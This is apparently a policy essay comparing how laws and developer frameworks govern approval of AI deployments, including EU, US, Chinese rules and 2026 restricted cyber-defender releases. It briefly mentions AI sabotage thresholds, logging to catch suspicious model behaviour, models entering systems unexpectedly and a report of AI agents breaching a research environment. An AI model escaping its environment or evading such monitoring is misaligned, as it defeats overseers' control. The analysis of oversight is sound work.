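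The third step is the difficult one because Article 46, unlike the US emergency rule for medicines, waives the procedure without lowering the standard. The regulator must decide within days whether the system meets that standard, without the assessment that was supposed to support the decision. It might approve the supplier's unfinished paperwork without much checking, or refuse a useful system because it can't be sure. A region that floods most winters could avoid this choice by asking suppliers for test results in the summer.

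When the police delete the results of an unlawful search, they lose the advantage they gained from it, but deleting a ranked list of calls after a flood can't undo the rescues. It might even destroy the evidence that the system sent boats to the wrong houses. Unlike Article 5, Article 46 doesn't require the authority to delete the underlying data, so investigators might be able to reconstruct some of the decisions from the calls. It would be safer to take the outputs away from the civil-protection authority and keep a sealed copy for investigators.

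The authority also needs to know which regulator to ask for emergency permission. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, member states had to designate these regulators by 2 August 2025, but the Omnibus cites delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports researchers' concern that leaving so much to individual countries could make enforcement uneven. Two towns on either side of a border might get different answers about the same system. If the system's supplier also made the general-purpose model it is built on, the AI Office would supervise the system, and the text leaves some doubt about whether the Office or the national regulator would grant the emergency permission.

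### What Europe can withdraw but doesn't approve

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, including frontier models. Developers of the most capable ones must notify the Commission, evaluate and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, but they don't need anyone's approval before release. A company can release a model able to break into computers without signing a declaration of conformity for the model itself, although a company that sells software for sorting job applicants will have to sign one before launch.

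The European Commission can later request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", according to the current text on its *Article 93* page. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any promises the provider offers to reduce serious risks.

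Article 93 has no separate procedure for urgent cases, although the Commission could skip the optional dialogue. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the Commission could do little more than stop the developer from offering further downloads in Europe.

#### Military, national-security and research uses

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. An army could therefore use a call-ranking system in a war without following Article 46. This exclusion gives governments far more freedom than the emergency exceptions do, because it has no time limit and requires no report. Because it covers only these purposes, a supplier that sold the same system to a city ambulance service would have to follow the Act for that sale.

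The Act also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is less clear whether the Act covers a company's internal use. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, but the exclusion for development might still cover much of what a frontier developer does with an unreleased model.

### US agencies can waive their own rules

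No general US statute requires a company to obtain consent before releasing an AI model, although the White House has used export controls against one developer and set up voluntary testing by executive order. Federal agencies have rules for the AI they use themselves. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency management, issued memorandum M-25-21, giving agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, and human oversight.

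Each agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The first ground fits a defensive deployment well. If a federal agency needed a system to rank calls during a flood, and a month of testing would leave people stranded, the officer could waive the tests.

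The second ground is much broader, because an agency could describe almost any serious delay as an impediment to its operations. The officer reports the waiver to OMB but doesn't need its consent. In Europe a separate regulator decides whether the flood authority may keep using the system, whereas in the United States the official who waives the rules works for the agency that wants to use the system. The American arrangement is quicker and may draw on better knowledge of the agency's work, but the decision is more likely to favour the agency. An agency could keep most of the speed by letting its own officer grant a waiver for two weeks and requiring an outsider's consent to extend it.

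The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national-security systems. It also doesn't bind a developer that sells to the public, though an agency might refuse to buy a product that can't pass its tests.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews those risks when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The company may change the framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

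SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Developers don't need an urgency exception to launch quickly, because the law doesn't require them to wait for approval.

New York came closer to regulating the launch itself. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers still would not have needed consent to deploy, because they would have judged the risk first and the state could have disagreed only later. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition and follows California more closely, requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

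Illinois's SB 315 adds the annual outside audit that Tam describes. An annual audit is a poor substitute for approval when companies release new models every few months, since a company might release and retire a model between audits. None of the three states requires an official's consent before release.

### China's filing requirement

China controls launches of AI services, at least those aimed at the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice the filing works much like a licence, because officials examine the service and the company waits for them to accept the filing before it launches.

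A technical document from 2024 describes the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and checks a sample of the model's answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse. The tests mostly concern what the model tells its users, including political content, discrimination and invasions of privacy. A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers, so approval under these rules is weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

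The measures don't apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal use or services offered only abroad. They contain no express exception for urgent launches. In an emergency, a developer with a useful tool would have to wait for the regulator or offer the tool only to selected institutions.

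### What the law leaves to the developer

Of these rules, only China's clearly distinguish between opening a flaw-finding model to the public and limiting it to fifty maintainers. The public plan would normally require a filing, but the limited one probably wouldn't. In the European Union, the developer could choose either plan without asking anyone, subject to its general duties and a possible request under Article 93. California's reporting duties would be the same under either plan, and New York will have similar rules from January.

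China's rules distinguish between services by who can use them, and don't give faster treatment to those with a defensive purpose. The exceptions in the EU AI Act do depend on a threat, but they let only public authorities start using a system before requesting authorisation. A company that wants to warn hospitals about a flaw has no comparable power, though it seldom needs one, because the Act rarely requires companies to wait for approval before a release.

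Legal requirements for consent mostly depend on how someone will use a system or who will receive it, and less on the model's most dangerous abilities. So a developer can usually decide for itself how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether a threat justifies moving faster, and who inside the company has the final say. California comes closest to regulating who has the final say, but a company could comply by publishing a framework that gives the decision to its chief executive.

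## Developers' own rules for approving deployments

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, the kind of document California now requires from large developers. Eleven other companies have since adopted one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all given the final decision on a release to their own managers.

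### From risk assessment to release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version. Google DeepMind published version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* dates from February 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta may have changed details of their frameworks since.

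| Developer | Who assesses the risk and advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who is only told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts, who draft a Risk Report | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The board, through its ordinary powers over the company | Usually the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | The chief executive or a delegate | The board, advised by its Safety and Security Committee | Staff and the public |
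| Google DeepMind | Staff, who write a safety case | An "appropriate corporate governance body" | Not specified | Governments, for some serious risks |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |

At Anthropic, staff experts write a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. Colleagues criticise the draft, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, a staff member who oversees the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it may go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

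Risk Reports do not accompany each launch, so a lot depends on the RSO, whose duties include approving relevant deployment decisions. This appears to give the RSO a veto, but the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive, and it gives the RSO no fixed term or protection from dismissal.

The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. To stop a launch that the directors supported, the trust would have to replace them, and the new directors would have to overrule the chief executive, by which time the model would probably be public. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's October 2026 share-sale filing, Anthropic's seven co-founders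 also hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

The trust can more plausibly influence decisions through evidence. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers (Anthropic 2026, list of changes). An outside reviewer can tell the trust things that the executives have missed or played down. But the review comes after the executives have decided. Reviewers normally receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and then have 30 days to comment.

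One such review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), took longer. It appeared on 5 November and examined an August report about the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's post, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

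OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

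OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet the legal requirements of California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach.

The Google DeepMind and Meta documents are vaguer about who decides. Google DeepMind's term, "appropriate corporate governance body", could mean anything from a committee of engineers to Google's chief executive. An earlier version of its document named several internal councils that might make the decision. Google DeepMind extends its safety reviews to some large internal deployments once a model could greatly accelerate AI research. Meta sorts models into three levels of risk and will release only those in the lowest, but the "leadership team" it refers to could mean almost any senior staff.

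### Defensive releases take the same route

None of the four policies sets a different approver or a shorter review for defensive releases, but they let developers relax safeguards for selected users. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry. In 2024 it described plans to vet such users on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. Under OpenAI's framework, limiting access to trusted people also counts as a safeguard against misuse.

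If OpenAI offered the flaw-finding model to fifty maintainers instead of the public, the limited release could justify different safeguards, but the same advisory group would make a recommendation and the same executive would decide. The capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 rewrite removed the references to cyber operations. Anthropic's chief executive and RSO could still consider cyber risk, the model's main danger, but no threshold in the policy would require them to.

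Keeping the same approvers adds little delay, because they all work in the same company. The policies have no outside check on whether a use is really defensive, and no date on which an exemption for trusted users must end.

### The pledge to pause

Until February 2026 Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. But version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* already allowed some flexibility. If a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

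Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic formally argues that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic can still pause, and says in its current policy that it would strongly consider doing so.

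Karnofsky, who set out the deployment problem in 2022, later led this rewrite. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. Williams and Freund accept this, but add that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding.

Williams and Freund also say that the old pledge gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to buy very expensive safeguards or stop work. The new policy makes such a declaration less burdensome. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. This is what one would expect if Williams and Freund are right about the incentive, but one declaration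 doesn't prove that the change made Anthropic more candid.

The drawback of that candour is that admitting to a danger no longer commits Anthropic to stopping. Williams and Freund think an honest policy is better than a pledge the company wouldn't keep, but suggest Anthropic could still have promised to get the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability. That would have left the company free to compete while requiring more than two people to agree to each such deployment.

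### When a rival goes ahead

A narrow competitor clause in the first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. This was close to an exception for defensive deployments. The second version, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, whether or not Anthropic's own model would protect anybody.

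The current clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic work differently.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A rival develops or releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms this | Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, but justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to it |
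| Who may invoke it | OpenAI's leadership, under its usual power to decide | The chief executive and RSO; the board and the trust must also approve if the argument plays "a major role" |
| What the company must publish | An acknowledgement that it has changed its safeguards, and information showing that they are still stronger than the rival's | A comparison with rivals, its effect on the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to seek regulation |

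OpenAI must also conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Suppose 100 criminals try to misuse its model, and OpenAI weakens its safeguards so that they stop 60% of them instead of 99%. Another 39 criminals get through. The change adds about eight successful attacks if four-fifths of those 39 could have done the same damage with the rival's model, and about 20 if only half could have. To judge the added risk, OpenAI would have to estimate how easily criminals could switch to its own competitor's model.

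Anthropic's extra approval is a better safeguard because it brings in people who do not run the company from day to day. However, the policy doesn't define "a major role" or name anyone else to judge it, so the chief executive and RSO would presumably decide whether their own argument needs the board's consent. Anthropic could easily fix this by requiring the board's approval whenever a Risk Report uses the comparison with rivals at all.

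Anthropic has also promised to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors. Both promises apply to "highly capable" models, which cross its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

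Neither promise would apply if even one careless rival were close behind, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and couldn't show that every competitor was safe. Yet Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. A third promise, to try to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces at similar cost, explicitly doesn't require delay.

The November announcement could make these promises relevant. Anthropic based its finding on what it expects from future models. In the safety report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company says it does not think that model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Zinner found that Anthropic was still evaluating the implications and had not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

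A rival's launch makes waiting to deploy more dangerous for other people only if the developer's model would protect them, or if the developer's influence makes other companies safer. Anthropic relies on the second claim, which may be right, but a company is badly placed to judge how much the world needs it. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide whether frontier developers' safety arguments are good enough.

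### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%.

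Several criteria concern who decides. A company should name a person accountable for each major risk, have a management risk committee that meets regularly, and define a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with development or deployment. The criteria also cover audits, board oversight and people who can challenge managers. Nearly every company failed to state in numbers how much risk it would accept or to specify what capabilities would make it pause.

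In July 2025, SaferAI rated Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. These ratings predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. They also measure what companies wrote down, so a score can depend more on how detailed a company's document is than on how careful the company is.

A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows why naming a risk owner is not enough. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) followed a *Financial Times* report that the company had divided the team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to its head of safety. This arrangement might satisfy the criterion on risk owners, but if those leaders were also responsible for finishing products, the Safety Advisory Group would receive its evidence from people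 with a reason to favour a launch.

### Conditions from outside the company

OpenAI's managers do face one legal constraint. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change on several conditions.

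The main condition concerns OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

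Kolter's committee at OpenAI can veto a launch, which is more power than Anthropic's policy normally gives its board or trust. But OpenAI does not need the committee's consent before each launch, so it can release a model if the committee does nothing. The committee also depends heavily on what OpenAI's staff tell it. It would be stronger if OpenAI had to send it the advisory group's recommendation a fixed number of days before launching any High or Critical model.

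The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and covers internal controls, external auditors and board committees. On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of these measures, as CNA (2026) reported:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for ensuring that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
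- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The announcement doesn't give auditors or board committees the power to stop a release, and a company that misses a date breaks no law. The measures could still matter inside a company, because a board committee that has to review compliance will at least receive a report, which will make it harder for its members to claim later that they were uninformed.

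*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), reports that the company has also given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants legislation to require this of the whole industry. Such evaluators could collect their own evidence before a launch, whereas the outside review of a Risk Report usually comes too late for that. Access alone does not let them refuse a deployment, but their evidence could make an official's or a director's veto much better informed.

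### The safety board that Microsoft did not ask

An approval rule has little value if staff can skip it without anyone noticing. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had used an early version of the then-unreleased GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

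According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the *Wall Street Journal*, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Altman told a senior colleague that the legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from the safety board's review. When the colleague checked, OpenAI's top lawyer did not know where Altman had got that idea.

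These accounts come partly from people who had fallen out with Altman, and the tests in India caused no known catastrophe. But Microsoft's own admission is enough to show that the safety board had formal but not real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms. It couldn't veto a test it didn't know about. OpenAI's directors were also unable to correct a false report of approval until one of them asked for proof.

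The simplest remedy is for a company to set up its servers so that a new model stays unavailable to outside users until each required approver has entered a personal code. The system would also produce a record that directors and auditors could read without asking the chief executive. Anthropic has a related plan to log all critical AI development inside the company and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it has followed its procedures, though this would find a skipped approval long after the launch.

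### Why stopping should need fewer people than starting

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe what a developer can do when a released model proves dangerous. It can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove a feature, forbid some uses or shut the model down. Each of these costs the company money and annoys its customers, so managers will be tempted to wait for more evidence. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend preparing with a dedicated team, a response plan, and contracts that warn customers about sudden restrictions.

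Their argument is also a reason to require fewer approvals for a stop and to accept them from more junior staff. An unnecessary stop usually does limited harm, and the company can reverse it the next day, but a delay in stopping a dangerous model may cause irreversible harm.

A suspicion far too weak to have prevented a release can justify a short halt. The illustrative defensive model from the earlier calculations had a benefit of 300 spread over 90 days, and would do harm of 500 if it was dangerous. Releasing it is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is below 37.5%. Halting it for two days forgoes about 7 of the benefit. If two days are enough to find out whether an alarm is genuine, and the halt prevents the harm, the halt is justified once the chance of danger exceeds about 1.3%. For the discretionary launch with a benefit of 10, a chance of roughly one in 2,000 is enough to justify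 the same halt.

A company could let any one of the three reviewers in that example order a halt. Under this rule, they would miss fewer than 1% of dangerous models but also halt 27% of safe ones. Halting that many safe models may be tolerable for two days but not for six months, so a halt should expire unless more senior people extend it, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a government project. If the alarm turns out to be genuine, restarting the model should need the same approvals as a release.

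Withdrawing a defensive model can put people at risk. If one of fifty maintainers' accounts shows suspicious activity during an attack, the developer should close that account before cutting off the others, and keep an older model ready for users who depend on the service. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their plan.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, let staff ask the Safety Advisory Group to speed up its review if a severe risk developed suddenly. The group's chair would work with the company's leaders on an immediate response. The framework had no similar provision for speeding up a release.

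## Restricted releases to cyber defenders in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected cyber defenders powerful models that can find software flaws, while withholding the models or their most dangerous abilities from the public. Each company decided on its own to deploy and chose the recipients. Both have published figures on the flaws that defenders found and repaired, which are some of the best evidence so far of what defensive access achieves.

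### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. The project gave eleven outside launch partners (usually counted as twelve, including Anthropic) access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic had not released to the public. The partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

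Anthropic said that defenders needed a head start. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and feared that some would not deploy them safely. In an update on 22 May, it said it had kept the model from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse.

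Anthropic chose the partners. Its announcement says the company discussed the model's abilities with US officials, but does not mention asking their permission. It also suggests that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after working with the US government, existing partners and open-source maintainers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new organisations could affect more than 100 million people.

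Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the project. It offered participants up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay for the model. They could buy it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all launch partners. This interest doesn't make the defensive need less real, but it means Anthropic was not a neutral judge of that need.

Some reports confuse Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, a later model that the US government suspended access to in June. For instance, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) correctly credits some July research to Mythos Preview but dates that model's launch to June. The Glasswing results published in May all came from Mythos Preview. The wider access that ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes in August was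 to Mythos 5.

### Who counted the flaws

Anthropic reported that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. It did not publish a full list, because details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, and it gave no total for how many the partners had fixed. R&D World calls all 10,000 "zero-days", meaning flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, but Anthropic's update does not make that claim.

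Mozilla's figure is more useful because it counts flaws that were fixed. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Some of the increase may be because Mozilla searched harder the second time.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and here it published each stage:

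| Serious flaws in open-source projects, to 22 May | Number | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high or critical | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
| Checked so far | 1,752 | Six outside security firms, or Anthropic in a few cases |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | The same |
| Confirmed as both real and high or critical | 1,094 | The same |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | Anthropic's estimate, partly using Claude's severity ratings |
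| Patched | 75 | Anthropic, partly by using Claude to look for patches |

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says the figure is low because many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do the repairs were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

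The backlog made further scanning of open-source software less urgent. On 22 May Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported, so a week's pause in scanning would have left maintainers with plenty to do. The pause would have delayed repairs more at a company such as Cloudflare, which was searching its own systems and could start fixing flaws at once. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the customers were fixing their own code.

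### OpenAI's wider circle

OpenAI admitted far more people through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February with identity checks and a limited set of partner organisations. On 14 April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. They could apply to use a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests.

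Two weeks later OpenAI opened the programme to vetted US agencies at every level of government. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that the company did not think it should be the "sole determinants of who gets access" (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). She said the company would take some guidance from the White House, but OpenAI still ran the programme.

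In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, which combines its models with coding tools for approved defenders. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* reports that OpenAI then released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber model to a limited group after a preview. Security companies could also build GPT-5.5 into their own products, so their customers benefited without using the model directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* reports that OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, Red and Blue, in August.

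In September, OpenAI used the same approach for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. A single model can therefore have both a commercial and a defensive deployment, and an approver could consent to either one alone.

OpenAI also publishes results from Patch the Planet, its project to repair open-source software. The *Daybreak* page lists 65 projects, 1,885 findings, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers accepted. Acceptance is good evidence that a repair is sound, because the people responsible for the code have judged it. OpenAI's 458 out of 1,885 is not comparable with Anthropic's 75 out of 530, because OpenAI's findings include some that nobody had yet confirmed, while Anthropic counted only serious flaws.

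### Defenders outside the first group

*Allies.* All eleven of Glasswing's outside launch partners are headquartered in the United States. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access by 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). At the rate Commey assumes, a sophisticated adversary would have about a 14% chance of getting an equivalent tool within those eight weeks.

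OpenAI's April plan promised to give allies access "over time". *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that by November the company had given its cyber models to NATO, ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. ENISA used them to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, all of which now have published fixes. Poland's cyber response team, CERT Polska, found six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. These defenders knew which systems mattered to them and which were under attack, information that a developer in San Francisco probably would not have had.

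*Small utilities and hospitals.* Anthropic's June expansion added organisations in power, water and healthcare, but Anthropic preferred targets whose failure could affect 100 million people, which favours large operators and their suppliers. Many small operators could not run such a model anyway. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes to reach them through security vendors and other trusted intermediaries. This is sensible, although the intermediary then decides which hospital gets help first. In September OpenAI pledged $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, starting in the United States, with a pilot for public-sector and water-system defenders.

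Some open-source maintainers received reports of flaws without access to the model that found them. Both companies have since offered maintainers free or subsidised usage, but this doesn't give volunteers more time. OpenAI's project is meant to help with that by testing patches before sending them to maintainers.

### How wide the circle should be

OpenAI argues that attackers will not wait for defenders to finish a pilot. In August it said that other companies had released open-weight models with cyber capabilities only a few months behind the frontier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). If that is right, withholding a model from a small hospital protects the hospital from misuse of that model for a few months at most, and the hospital loses those months of preparation. OpenAI gains customers by admitting more users,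 so its estimate of the gap needs independent checking.

OpenAI developed the argument in October in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint for governments. It describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defence. OpenAI asks governments to pay for better defences and to require AI developers, hosting companies and users to secure their systems. Its wider programme includes strengthening public bodies that evaluate models before deployment.

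One reason to restrict a release to a small group is that each added recipient raises the chance that an attacker gains access. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker use its account. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% with 50 recipients, 18% with 200 and over 99.9% with 10,000. Anyone running a very large programme therefore has to assume that attackers will get into some accounts, and needs to monitor accounts and limit what each one can do.

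Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need advanced cyber tools. Since 6 October it has used three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page sets out:

| Tier | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access, for finding and checking flaws and responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
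| Red Team Access, for authorised test attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access, for testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Former Glasswing members move to the top tier. Anthropic reviews every application for that tier with the US government, but has not said whether the government can refuse one. Applicants waiting for a decision on a higher tier can use any lower tier they qualify for. This handles urgency well, because defenders can start most of their work within days and get the riskiest abilities only after a fuller review. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

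### What another approver might have done

The repairs at Mozilla, ENISA and MikroTik show that vetted defenders can use these models to fix real flaws. The MikroTik case is the most persuasive because attackers were already active. The larger totals don't show how many attacks the repairs prevented, because criminals might never have found some of the flaws and defenders might have found others with public models.

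The results are even weaker evidence about who should approve such releases. A regulator with the same test results might have approved the same fifty organisations a week later, admitted hospitals sooner or refused altogether, and nobody can observe those alternatives. The lack of a known disaster is also weak evidence, because a developer that accepts a 10% chance of severe harm will look prudent nine times out of ten.

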